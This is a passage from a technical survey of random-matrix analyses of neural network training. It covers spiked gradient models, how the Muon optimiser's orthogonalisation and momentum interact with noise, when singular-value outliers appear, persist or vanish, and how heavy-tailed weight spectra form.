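The full-rank update raises the largest singular value more, but it leaves no isolated value to identify the gradient's main direction.

Muon approximates the polar factor with about five steps of the Newton–Schulz polynomial method. K steps multiply a very small singular value by about 3.44ᴷ, which is roughly 480 for K = 5 (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *Phases of Muon*). In the tanh example, the remainder's typical singular values are about 1 per cent of the gradient's Frobenius norm, so five steps raise most of them to about 1.

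### The minibatch gradient is itself a spiked matrix

Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is the mean gradient plus sampling noise. If the mean gradient is λuvᵀ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each entry, dividing the gradient by s√d gives exactly the spiked model, with θ = λ/(s√d). The noise therefore inflates the gradient's top singular value and rotates the corresponding singular vectors before the optimiser takes a step. The standard deviation s is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size doubles θ. For a square layer, going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises the overlap from 0 to 0.75.

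Gradient descent adds the true spike ηλuvᵀ to the weights, without this inflation, and the sampling noise adds to the noise already in W₀. If the gradient has θ = 2 and ηλ = 2, and its sampling noise is unrelated to W₀, the noise variance in the weights doubles. The bulk edge is then at 2.83 and the outlier at 3, with an overlap of 0.5 with the true directions. Without sampling noise, the outlier would be at 2.5 with an overlap of 0.75.

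Orthogonalisation isn't linear, so noise affects the signal differently. If Q is the polar factor of a noisy square gradient, its component along the signal, uᵀQv, converges to

(2/π) · [1/θ + (1 − 1/θ²) · arctan θ].

This follows from writing Q = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ (GGᵀ + t²)⁻¹G dt and repeating the earlier two-by-two calculation at each t.

| Gradient spike θ | Overlap of the gradient's top singular vectors | Signal component in Q |
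|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Muon's update contains some signal even when the spike is below the threshold and the top singular vectors can't be used to identify the signal. Each of the N singular directions is slightly aligned with the signal, and with equal weights, their contributions add up. But the update's component along the signal cannot exceed 1, and the noise directions also have weight 1.

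### Averaging before orthogonalising

Momentum, the running average Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ with coefficient β < 1, raises the spike strength θ before orthogonalisation. If the mean gradient stays fixed and the noise is independent between steps, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), which is 6.2 at β = 0.95. A gradient spike of strength 0.5 then has strength 3.1 in the average, and its component in Q rises from 0.39 to 0.92.

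Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation of why Muon averages first in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*. They assume a fixed low-rank signal plus noise that is uncorrelated between steps but need not be Gaussian. With T = 1/(1 − β), they prove that the noise singular values shrink at least as fast as (2T − 1)^(−1/4), with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. This bound is conservative, guaranteeing a 2.5-fold reduction at β = 0.95. For a rank-one signal in a non-square Gaussian matrix, they also prove that the signal component vanishes without momentum if the signal's strength stays fixed while the matrix grows. This agrees with the table, because θ then goes to zero in the scaling used here.

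To test the idea on real gradients, Li and colleagues froze a small GPT-style language model at step 3000 of 5100 and collected 500 minibatch gradients. In an attention layer, momentum reduced the small singular values more than the large ones. Alignment with the mean gradient rose with β when the gradients were averaged before orthogonalisation, but not when each was orthogonalised first. They found the same during live training, using a sliding window of 50 gradients as the reference. In this second test, the momentum average and the reference are not independent, because at β = 0.95 they contain largely the same minibatches. Full training runs of this model and a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model also reached lower validation loss when averaging came first.

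They point out that their alignment score depends on the length of the update as well as its direction. Cosine similarity ignores length and reverses the order in the example with θ = 0.5 and N = 1000, giving 0.03 for averaging first, 0.08 for orthogonalising first and 0.10 for momentum with no orthogonalisation. When the signal lies in a single direction, giving every other direction equal weight is a poor choice. The case for Muon therefore depends on gradients having useful signal in many directions.

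Near the end of training, when noise dominates, orthogonalisation may make updates noisier. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every gradient entry. Muon's average update is then a rescaled gradient step, so ordinary momentum with a suitable learning rate has the same average effect. Without momentum, and for large square matrices, Muon's updates have 1.39 times the variance of gradient updates with the same average. The table's formula gives the same ratio, because the signal component is 0.85θ for small θ and 1/0.85² is about 1.39.

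Momentum lowers this excess because the nonlinear part of the noise loses its correlation between steps faster than the linear part. At β = 0.95, Xie calculates a long-run ratio of 1.08 for 64 by 64 matrices. The ratio stays above 1 for every β, which suggests switching from Muon to ordinary momentum late in training, but Xie has not tested this in a full training run.

Paquette and colleagues study how much averaging is enough in linear regression with an N by N weight matrix, where each example contributes a rank-one gradient, as in a neural network layer. When the effective batch size B(1 + β)/(1 − β) is well below N, exact orthogonalisation fails to resolve the weaker directions of the data and convergence slows. Stopping after a few Newton–Schulz steps helps because the smallest singular values then stay below 1. At β = 0.95, a layer with N = 1024 reaches the transition at a batch size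 of about 26 examples, but this number may not carry over to language models, where each example contains many tokens.

Above the transition, the better method depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Muon and sign updates converge at the same rate up to a constant factor. If the variances fall off as a power law with exponent α, Paquette and colleagues find that sign updates perform better for α below 1, and that Muon performs better for α above 2 when the target also has enough weight in the low-variance directions. In other cases, the better method depends on how low a loss one wants to reach.

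### A noise edge measured from split minibatches

To apply the threshold to a real gradient, we need its noise level. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis, 2026) estimates it by splitting each minibatch in half. Half the difference between the two halves' gradients contains no signal on average but has the same noise covariance as the full minibatch gradient. Its mean squared entry gives s², and the noise edge is s(√N + √d), multiplied by a factor for momentum. For the paper's variant of momentum, this factor settles at 0.17 when β = 0.95.

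In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, between 93.7 and 97.1 per cent of the singular values lay below this edge. Yet in every matrix analysed, the singular directions below the edge together aligned positively with a gradient from independent data. The spiked model predicts both findings if the gradient contains signals below the threshold, because their contributions add up even though no single singular vector recovers them.

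The percentages are approximate because real gradient noise is stronger in some entries than in others. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) shows that, for symmetric matrices, unequal noise variances can raise or lower the detection threshold, depending on how they are distributed.

Chaitanya and colleagues then gave all directions below the edge one shared weight, larger than the weight of those above it. They compared this with standard Muon in 30 runs that continued training models with 14 to 410 million parameters on six text collections. The final loss was lower by an average of 0.073 to 0.147 per cent of the loss before the extra training, depending on the variant. A finer rule that gives each direction its own weight gained 0.022 per cent, so all the gains are small.

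### When equal weights help

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, ask when an orthogonalised step promises a larger drop in the loss than a gradient step. They define the nuclear rank of a gradient G as

nr(G) = (sum of its singular values)² / (sum of their squares).

This is 1 for a rank-one matrix and N for a matrix whose N nonzero singular values are equal. The other quantity is the stable rank of the layer's inputs A, which is the squared Frobenius norm of A divided by its squared operator norm. A small stable rank means one direction dominates the inputs.

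The comparison comes from two ways of bounding the curvature of the loss. A change U in the weights changes the layer's output by UA, whose Frobenius norm is at most ‖A‖ · ‖U‖_F and also at most ‖A‖_F · ‖U‖. Minimising the loss under the first bound gives gradient descent, and under the second it gives an orthogonalised step. The orthogonalised step has the better guarantee when nr(G) is at least the stable rank of A.

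For the first layer in the tanh example, the criterion favours gradient descent. The gradient's nuclear rank could be as high as about 140, because the remainder adds little to the operator norm but a lot to the sum of singular values. That is still below the stable rank of the 1000 Gaussian inputs, which is about 250. Davis and Drusvyatskiy likewise use ordinary gradient steps for the first layer and orthogonalise only the inner layers.

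Inner layers are different because ReLU outputs are never negative. Their common mean creates one dominant direction, which keeps their stable rank low at any width. Davis and Drusvyatskiy analyse a model with fixed ReLU features and train only the next layer's weights, starting from zero. The features' second-moment matrix B has one eigenvalue of order d and the rest of order 1. The first gradient is proportional to W♯B, where W♯ holds the teacher's weights. It therefore has a large spike, and its nuclear rank stays bounded as d grows.

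One gradient step can remove the gradient's spike. Along an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so the eigenvalue enters the next gradient as λ(1 − ηλ). If η is 1/(c + λ₁), where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue and c is a constant, the top value falls from order d to about c, while the others barely change. The gradient's nuclear rank is then proportional to d for a typical teacher. With a more ordinary learning rate, removing the spike takes about log d steps, and the nuclear rank then stays high for about d steps. In simulations of the first step, the initial nuclear rank stayed flat as the number of features grew, while the rank after one step grew about linearly.

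In a small GPT-style model, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found low stable ranks and mostly large nuclear ranks in the inner layers throughout training. With SwiGLU features, which multiply two signals and have a mean near zero, the stable rank grew with width and, as their criterion predicted, gradient descent beat the orthogonalised method. However, their argument compares guarantees for only a single step, and it compares the orthogonalised method with gradient descent rather than with Adam, its practical competitor.

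An optimiser can work about as well as Muon without making the singular values equal. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, tested an optimiser called Kaon, which keeps the gradient's singular vectors but replaces its singular values with random numbers. Kaon closely matched Muon in training GPT-2-type models, including in a comparison over three random seeds with tuned learning rates. Another optimiser, Freon, replaces each singular value σ with σ^(1−2c), up to an overall scale. Muon corresponds to c = 1/2, and values such as 2/3, which give the strongest gradient directions the least weight, worked about as well. Setting the largest singular values to zero and keeping the rest improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon.

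These results are compatible with the nuclear-rank criterion, which explains why weakening a dominant direction can help but does not favour equal weights over the alternatives. Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's success mainly to step sizes that suit its updates. In the tanh example, the gradient's leading singular value is about 86 times a typical one in the remainder, so Freon with c = 2/3 would give the leading direction less than a quarter of the weight of a typical remainder direction. An optimiser can therefore train a language model well without making the gradient's strongest direction the strongest direction of its update.

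## What happens to the outliers after the first step?

A second gradient step can add outliers in new directions, because the second gradient is no longer close to rank one. Moniri and Hassani prove this for a two-layer network whose second-layer weights a stay fixed. In the first gradient, all the slopes σ′(h) had the same mean, μ₁. The first step then moves neuron i's h by about μ₁η₁aᵢŷ, where ŷ = β₁·x is the output of the linear function that the first step learned. The mean slope now depends on aᵢŷ, and each power of aᵢŷ contributes a rank-one term. The second update is therefore close to

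η₂ · Σₖ (k + 1)cₖ₊₁(μ₁η₁)ᵏ · aᵏ⁺¹β₂,ₖᵀ, where β₂,ₖ is the average of yŷᵏx.

Here aᵏ⁺¹ is the vector a with each entry raised to the power k + 1, cₖ is the k-th Hermite coefficient of σ, and the average is over the second batch. If η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the k-th term has an operator norm of order N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), so it can stand out from the bulk only if k is at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁).

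| k | Pattern over neurons | Input direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | average of yx | none |
| 1 | a² | average of yŷx | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1/2 |
| 2 | a³ | average of yŷ²x | 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 |

When α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, the second step adds no new direction. Two steps on the same batch are then equivalent to one step with learning rate η₁ + η₂. This always happens if the first learning rate stays constant as the network grows, however large the second is within the allowed range.

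For the teacher y = x₁ + x₁x₂, a second step can find a direction that the first step could not. Apart from sampling noise, the first step learns only the direction x₁, so ŷ is approximately x₁. The product yŷ is then approximately x₁² + x₁²x₂, whose linear part is x₂, so the term with k = 1 points along x₂. This requires a nonzero c₂, which rules out tanh.

### Reusing the first batch

Some directions can be learned only if both steps use the same examples. The vector β₁ contains yx/n for each training example, and x·x is about d, so the prediction ŷ for that example contains (d/n)y. The average of yŷ²x therefore contains (d/n)² times the average of y³x. For the teacher y = H₃(z) = z³ − 3z, with z = β*·x, the label is uncorrelated with z, but the average of y³z is 324. The second step can therefore find β* with n proportional to d, whereas a single step needs about d³ examples.

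Moniri and Hassani prove that this alignment vanishes when the second step uses a fresh batch. Reusing the first batch doesn't help if the teacher is even, like H₂. Flipping the sign of z then leaves y unchanged, so no function of y is correlated with z, and β* stays hidden after two steps.

The theorems assume a polynomial σ and teacher, but the main simulation used tanh for σ and H₃ for the teacher. It had 14,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples, and the learning rates were N^0.3 and N^0.4, or about 20 and 52. The weights had one outlier after the first step and two after the second, which fits the theory because c₂ = 0 removes the k = 1 term. These exponents put the k = 2 term exactly at the boundary, where whether it is visible depends on constants. Here its component along β* alone has a strength of about 10, well above the threshold of 1.09.

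The largest outlier pointed along β₁, which is pure sampling noise for this teacher. With a reused batch, the second, smaller outlier aligned with the teacher's direction β*. With a fresh batch, neither outlier aligned with it.

These spikes are simpler than the coupled spikes that Lauditi and colleagues treat. When *a* is fixed and the gradient of the loss does not depend on the network's output, the second update depends on W₀ only through a remainder that vanishes in the limit.

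### An outlier that training makes permanent

Longer training is easiest to follow in a linear network h = Wx whose labels come from a rank-one teacher uvᵀ of strength 1. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* solves this model. With unlimited data and equal input variances, each step moves W a fraction η of the way to the teacher, so after t steps

Wₜ = (1 − η)ᵗW₀ + [1 − (1 − η)ᵗ]uvᵀ.

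This is exactly the spiked model, but the bulk shrinks as the spike grows. If the initial weights have variance g/d and η is below 1, an outlier appears after

t = log(1 + √g · γ^(1/4)) / (−log(1 − η))

steps. For a square matrix with g = 1, this takes 7 steps at η = 0.1 and 69 steps at η = 0.01. The outlier then stays, and its singular vectors converge to u and v.

The result is a phase diagram in the learning rate and the initial variance, with phases named after those in magnetism. The table gives the ranges for a square matrix with g = 4.

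| Region | Learning rate η | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| First disordered phase | below 0.67 | appears after more than one step |
| Ferromagnetic phase | 0.67 to 1 | appears after one step and stays |
| Paramagnetic regime | 1 to 2 | appears after one step, but may not stay |
| Second disordered phase | above 2 | none after one step |

A larger initial variance narrows the ferromagnetic phase, because the first step then has to overcome more noise.

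When η is above 1, each step overshoots the teacher, and the outlier can disappear and reappear. With η = 1.9 and g = 1 in a square matrix, the ratio of the spike to the bulk's scale is 2.1 after one step, 0.2 after two and 2.4 after three. The outlier is missing after steps 2, 4 and 6, but it is present after every step from step 7 on. When η is above 2, the weights diverge.

For single-layer tanh and ReLU networks, the paper derives approximate boundaries for the first step. In simulations, these boundaries still roughly separated the regions after 75 steps, although the ferromagnetic phase had expanded to lower learning rates. Above the upper boundary, the initial alignment with the teacher had faded.

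With a finite data set, the learning rate has an upper limit even on the first step. When n = d, the sample variances of the inputs range from 0 to 4 across directions. A step with η = 1 would remove the initial weights exactly if all the variances were 1, but it multiplies them by −3 in directions where the variance is 4. Raising η therefore strengthens the spike but also widens the bulk. For N = d/2 and g = 1, the outlier appears and then disappears as η increases, whereas with unlimited data it would remain once it had appeared.

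### Outliers that disappear during training

Unequal input variances and noisy labels can make an outlier disappear during training even when the steps are small. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, show this in another linear model with a rank-one teacher. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their main example, the inputs have variance 1 in half of the directions and λ² in the other half. After training for time t, a direction of variance λ² contains

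- the initial weights, multiplied by e^(−λ²t)
- the teacher, multiplied by 1 − e^(−λ²t)
- fitted label noise, multiplied by (1 − e^(−λ²t))/λ.

If all variances are 1, the teacher and the label noise grow by the same factor while the initial weights fade, so the signal can only become easier to see. But with λ = 0.1, the slow directions take 100 times as long to train and end up with ten times as much label noise in their weights. The teacher becomes visible early, as the fast directions train, but the slow directions later widen the bulk until it covers the outlier.

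Coeurdoux and colleagues distinguish three regimes. The ranges below are for λ = 0.1 and as many examples as inputs. Their paper reports the lower limit of 1.69, and the upper limit of about 6.6 follows from its equation for late times.

| Teacher strength | Outlier |
|---|---|
| below 1.69 | never appears |
| 1.69 to about 6.6 | appears, then disappears |
| above about 6.6 | appears and stays |

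In simulations of 500 by 500 matrices, a teacher of strength 6 produced an outlier that later merged with the bulk. As the variances become more equal, the middle regime shrinks and eventually disappears.

The equations for the bulk and the outlier are proved for the matrix plus its transpose, not for the singular values of the weights, which are harder to analyse. Numerical scans support the conjecture that only these three regimes exist. In the middle regime, the overlap with the teacher peaked after the outlier appeared and before it disappeared, and Coeurdoux and colleagues propose this as the best time to stop training.

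This stopping time does not necessarily give the lowest test error. The teacher's part of the weights only grows, so it remains after the outlier disappears. The noise in the slow directions has weights ten times larger but multiplies inputs ten times smaller, so it adds no more to the prediction error than noise in the fast directions. It therefore affects the spectrum much more than the predictions. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the link between overlap and test error to future work.

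Simulations show the same rise and fall in less restrictive settings. When the input variances followed a power law, teachers of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a while, but one of strength 10 stayed visible. In a two-layer tanh network, outliers aligned with the teacher appeared in both layers at the same time and later disappeared from both. In a small attention model, the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, behaved the same way, but the key matrix, which helps determine how much weight each input gets, had outliers orthogonal to the teacher.

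### Outliers that carry no target signal

The earlier online-training simulation by Demir and Doğan produced a large outlier in the part of the weights orthogonal to the teacher's direction. Each training example changes this part by

−(η/N) · v xᵀ,

where x is the orthogonal part of the input and vᵢ = e · aᵢ · σ′(hᵢ), with e the prediction error. The inputs point in a new random direction at every step, so one might expect the updates to add only unstructured noise. But the vectors v share a pattern over neurons from step to step, because they all contain the second-layer weights a, which change slowly. The updates therefore add up to a few strong spikes. Each has a consistent output direction, and its input direction is a random sum of past inputs.

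This also explains the outlier's size. A sum of T random inputs has length about √(Td), so if T and N are proportional to d, the spike's strength grows as √d while the edge of the initial bulk stays fixed. In the simulations, the outlier's squared singular value was about 63, and halving the network's dimensions roughly halved this value, consistent with √d growth in the spike's strength.

The orthogonal outlier need not be a separate outlier in the full weight matrix. Its squared singular value is about 63, which is 40 per cent of the total squared weight along the teacher's direction, about 158. If the orthogonal part and the part along the teacher have the same pattern over neurons, they combine into one spike with squared strength 158 + 63 = 221 and an overlap of about 0.71 with the teacher. In that case, the noise tilts the learned direction, much as sampling noise tilts β in the first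 step. The patterns probably match only partly, because ReLU slopes differ between neurons.

The orthogonal spike can raise the test error because it shifts many neurons together. On a new input, the size of this shift is random and unrelated to the label, and the second layer can add up the shifts instead of averaging them out. Demir and Doğan prove that this adds a non-negative variance term to the error of an approximate model of the network. In a simulation with 300 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, freezing the neurons' orthogonal directions gave a lower test error than ordinary training, although the signal grew at a similar rate in both. Freezing also stopped the orthogonal weights from growing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spike.

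So an outlier in a trained layer is evidence that many updates shared a direction, but the shared direction may be on the output side only. For cases where the teacher is unknown, *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* suggests comparing the top singular vectors of networks that start from different random weights. This is a possible check, but networks trained on the same examples can also share sampling noise. In the H₃ example, β₁ would be the same in every network and still contain no information about the teacher. Comparing networks trained on separate data sets would be a better test.

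### From spikes to heavy tails

After many large steps, the spectrum may become heavy-tailed, without a clear bulk and separate outliers. The density of the squared singular values then falls off roughly as a power law over a wide range instead of ending at an edge. Many earlier explanations of heavy tails relied on the random choice of minibatches. For example, *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* sketches how minibatch noise could produce a power law by building up in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but describes this argument as purely schematic.

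Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, found that a heavy tail can form without minibatch noise. They trained the first layer of a tanh network with 1000 inputs and 1500 neurons, computing every gradient from the same 2000 examples. The teacher was the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the input's projection onto one direction. Ten large steps of either gradient descent or Adam were enough to produce the heavy tail.

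Their first Adam step moves every weight by 3.16η times its initial standard deviation, because they omit Adam's usual bias correction. They prove that the step's operator norm and Frobenius norm grow at the same rate with network size. In the proof, they argue that every sign in the gradient matches the sign in its rank-one part, which would make the two norms equal. In their simulations the ratio of operator norm to Frobenius norm was 0.83, so some signs must differ. The measured growth rate still agrees with the theorem. The earlier formula for the effect of flipped signs also gives a ratio of about 0.83 for this set-up.

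The measured norm gives the strength of the first spike when the initial weights are scaled to variance 1/d. The threshold for this layer is 1.11.

| Adam learning rate η | First spike's strength | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | absent at step 10,000, present at step 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | present at step 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 20 | begins by about step 50 |
| 1 | 101 | present at step 10 |

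The spiked model explains why a learning rate of η = 0.01 produced no outlier after the first step. The spectrum still became heavy-tailed later at this rate, which shows that an initial outlier speeds up this change but isn't necessary for it. At η = 0.2, the spectrum had a bulk and a spike after one step, and the bulk was starting to decay by step 5.

At η = 1, the first step also replaces most of the original bulk. With a norm ratio of 0.83, the part of the update outside the spike has about three times the variance of the initial weights. The updated weights are no longer a small perturbation of W₀, so a heavy tail after ten such steps is weak evidence of how the original bulk would respond to smaller steps.

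Kothapalli and colleagues measured the overlap (squared cosine) between the singular vectors of the weights and those of the latest update. After one Adam step with η = 1, the top singular vectors of the two matrices were almost the same. After ten steps, no single overlap dominated, and the overlaps decayed gradually across the singular directions. With more label noise, the largest overlaps after ten steps were about twice as high, although the spectra looked the same.

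Kothapalli and colleagues interpret these measurements as a spike spreading into the bulk, but one of their gradient-descent runs suggests that cancellation matters too. The largest value in the spectrum fell about tenfold between steps 5 and 6. To cause this drop, the update must have opposed the weights' top direction and had an operator norm at least two-thirds that of the weights. The squared cosine between the top output directions of the weights and the update was high just before the drop, but a squared cosine is the same whether the update strengthens a direction or cancels it.

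A heavy tail can contain useful features. In simulations with a teacher that depended on five directions, *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found five large outliers and a heavy-tailed bulk, and the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors aligned with the teacher's directions. But a heavier tail doesn't always mean a better network. Kothapalli and colleagues found that moderate tails went with lower test error when the teacher used softplus, while similar tails went with worse results when both teacher and network used tanh.

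### How many steps the change takes

Liu measured the time to a heavy tail in 330 runs with full-batch gradients, mostly with Adam, in networks with 200 to 1000 inputs. For runs that developed a heavy tail, the best fit was

number of steps ≈ C · Δ^(−0.626) · d^0.772,

where Δ is the gap between the top squared singular value and the squared bulk edge after the first step. The fit explains 68 per cent of the variation. Many runs with small gaps never reached a heavy tail while Liu was observing them. A separate analysis that included these runs also favoured a dependence on both Δ and d.

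The number of steps depends less on size than the formula suggests. For a strong first spike, Δ is proportional to η²N, and Liu kept N proportional to d, so the number of steps is proportional to η^(−1.25) · d^0.15. Doubling the learning rate cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2.4. Increasing the number of inputs from 200 to 1000 at the same learning rate raises it by only about a quarter.

Liu also proves a theorem that leads to this law, but the theorem assumes that updates spread over the weights' singular directions at a rate that depends on Δ and d in the same way, so the exponents come from the simulations. Measurements during training supported the assumption that the updates spread out, but deriving it from Adam's update rule remains an open problem.

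Gradient descent and repeated sign updates never met Liu's criterion for a heavy tail at the learning rates tested. Kothapalli and colleagues did obtain heavy tails with gradient descent, so this negative result may depend on the learning rates or the criterion. The result for sign updates is more informative because Adam's first step is a sign update. A large first spike is therefore not enough to produce a heavy tail within the observed time, and the optimiser's later steps also matter.

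## Do trained networks show a fixed bulk with a few outliers?

Some trained networks show a fixed bulk with a few outliers, but language models don't. Lauditi and colleagues measured the weight spectra of three kinds of trained network, and only one, an image classifier with ten classes, fit this description.

An inequality for singular values helps explain why the bulk doesn't always stay fixed. If a layer's singular values are sorted before and after training, the sum of their squared changes is at most the squared Frobenius norm of the total update ΔW. If that norm is 5, at most 25 singular values can move by 1 or more, however wide the layer is. The bulk therefore barely changes if the Frobenius norm of ΔW is small compared with that of W₀, which is about √N. It also barely changes if ΔW has low rank, as noted earlier. To deform the bulk, training has to make a large change in many directions.

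### Three kinds of network

The image classifiers were residual networks (ResNets), convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. Lauditi and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 2048 channels, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with batches of 128. A convolution's weights form a four-dimensional array, which the researchers turned into a matrix by grouping one spatial index with the output channels and the other with the input channels. With 3 by 3 filters, a layer of width 256 becomes a 768 by 768 matrix.

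At every width, the bulk stayed on the Marchenko–Pastur curve while a few singular values left it. These outliers grew in much the same way at width 256 as at width 2048. However, the training was short. Lauditi and colleagues list 1,000 steps in their appendix, which is fewer than three passes through the 50,000 training images, though they refer to thousands of steps in the main text.

They then trained a ResNet18 of width 256 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The bulk moved left, and a tail grew beyond its upper edge. The last checkpoint they list, at a million images, comes after only about 980 steps, so longer training can't explain the difference from CIFAR-10. Part of the leftward shift could come from the plotting. If they rescaled the matrix by the variance of its trained entries, the average squared singular value would stay fixed, so a growing tail would push the other values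 down.

The language models had six layers and 3 to 24 attention heads, giving widths from 192 to 1536. After training on 4 billion tokens of web text, their spectra no longer fitted a constant bulk with finitely many outliers.

| Network | Outputs | Width | Optimiser | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | 10 | 256–2048 | SGD | fixed bulk, a few outliers |
| ImageNet ResNet18 | 1,000 | 256 | Adam | shifted bulk, tail beyond the edge |
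| Language models | about 50,000 | 192–1536 | Adam with weight decay | no fixed bulk |

Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the two cases don't fit because their number of outputs is comparable to the width or larger. But the optimiser also changed. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes the original noise too. With a decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, 100,000 steps multiply the initial weights by about 0.05, so any bulk left at the end is mostly new. A cleaner test would merge the ImageNet classes into 10 or 100 groups and keep everything else the same.

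### As many directions as outputs

The leading part of the first gradient has at most one direction per output, which is few for ten classes but no real limit for a large vocabulary. To see what happens in between, Lauditi and colleagues take one gradient step in a linear network whose number of outputs, K, grows in proportion to its width. With unlimited Gaussian data and a random linear teacher, the weights become

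W₁ = W₀ + (κ/√(Kd)) · AB.

A is the N × K matrix of output weights, B is the K × d matrix of the teacher's coefficients, and both have standard Gaussian entries. The constant κ is the learning rate times the richness of the μP scaling.

Each output adds a spike of strength about κ√(N/K), which is of order 1, like the spikes in earlier sections. But the K spikes together change a typical weight by κ times its initial size. This makes the update comparable to W₀ in Frobenius norm, so the whole bulk can move.

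The result is simplest for a layer with many more neurons than inputs or outputs. Before the step, all d singular values are close to √γ. After it, the squared singular values divided by γ are

1 + κ² · (eigenvalues of BᵀB/K),

and their upper edge is 1 + κ²(1 + √(d/K))². Take κ = 1. With a quarter as many outputs as inputs, three quarters of the values stay at 1 and the rest spread out between 2 and 10. With four times as many outputs as inputs, none stay at 1, and the entire bulk lies between 1.25 and 3.25.

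The upper edge can still settle down as the network gets wider, which matters for reusing a learning rate across widths. For large N/d, the relative correction to the squared edge is

(d/N) · [√χ + χ/(κ²(1 + √χ))], with χ = K/d.

For χ = 4 and κ = 1, the correction is 3.3d/N, so the layer needs about 33 times as many neurons as inputs to reduce it to 10 per cent.

For general shapes, the bulk shifts and broadens as the number of outputs grows, and Lauditi and colleagues see a qualitative resemblance to trained language models. In their model, having many outputs is enough to deform the bulk, at least in one step. This doesn't establish that many outputs are the main cause in a real network. The model's teacher also gives every output equal weight, while some words in a language are far more common than others.

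### When many spikes leave the bulk together

The usual BBP threshold applies to a fixed number of spikes. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, derive its replacement for when the number of spikes r grows in proportion to the matrix's dimensions. They start with r spikes of equal strength θ.

Noise mixes the r directions with one another, so their singular values spread into a second band instead of piling up at one point. For strong spikes in a square matrix, the approximation in Forner and colleagues puts this band at

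θ + 1/θ ± √(2r/N).

In a 1000 by 1000 matrix, the half-width is 0.14 for ten spikes and 0.45 for a hundred. The transition is now the strength at which a gap opens between the two bands. For γ at most 1 and a small share r/N, it happens at

θ² ≈ √γ · [1 + (3/2)(1 + √γ)^(2/3) · (r/N)^(1/3)].

The cube root makes the threshold rise steeply as soon as the share is above zero. For a square matrix, free probability gives an exact answer. With ρ = r/N, the critical θ² is the minimum of

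(1 − ρ)/w + ρ(1 + w)/(1 − w)²

over w between 0 and 1.

| Share of directions with a spike | Strength needed for a separate band |
|---|---|
| vanishing (fixed number of spikes) | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.12 |
| 1% | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.55 |
| 50% | 1.73 |

If one per cent of the directions in a large square layer carry spikes of strength 1.2, the spectrum has no gap, even though each spike would produce an outlier on its own. A missing gap is therefore not evidence that training added only weak directions.

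Forner and colleagues derive their equation with the non-rigorous replica method, but it agrees with an earlier result by Dozier and Silverstein and with simulations of matrices with up to 1000 columns. The equation also applies to spikes of unequal strength that are independent of the noise, so it covers the product AB in the one-step model. If the squared strengths follow an inverse-square power law, the noisy matrix keeps that power law in the upper part of its spectrum. A heavy tail can therefore be compatible with random noise plus many spikes of different strengths.

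### Learning rate, optimiser and batch size

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* made an early controlled comparison by training the same tanh network, with 1000 inputs and 1500 neurons, in four ways. The teacher was mostly a softplus function of one input direction.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | unchanged | 0.36 |
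| SGD | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.37 |
| SGD | 22 | unchanged bulk and one outlier | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.21 |

A linearised version of the network, with its features fixed at their starting values, had an error of 0.32. The two networks with unchanged spectra had higher errors.

A sweep over SGD learning rates, with every run trained to a training loss below 10⁻⁵, showed a learning-rate threshold much like the one for a single step. Below the threshold, the top singular value stayed at the bulk edge and its singular vector was only weakly aligned with the teacher. Above it, an outlier appeared and the alignment increased.

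The heavy tail appeared when the optimiser changed, so the table doesn't show that a higher learning rate alone turns one outlier into a tail. AdaGrad, another optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately, also produced a heavy tail. This network had a single output, so a heavy tail doesn't require many outputs, and Adam could explain some of what Lauditi and colleagues saw on ImageNet and in language models.

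The same paper gives a theoretical explanation for the unchanged spectra. It proves that if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is not too large, gradient descent fits the training data while the Frobenius norm of the total update stays bounded (in the scaling used here). By the inequality at the start of this section, only a vanishing share of the singular values can then move noticeably, though outliers are still possible.

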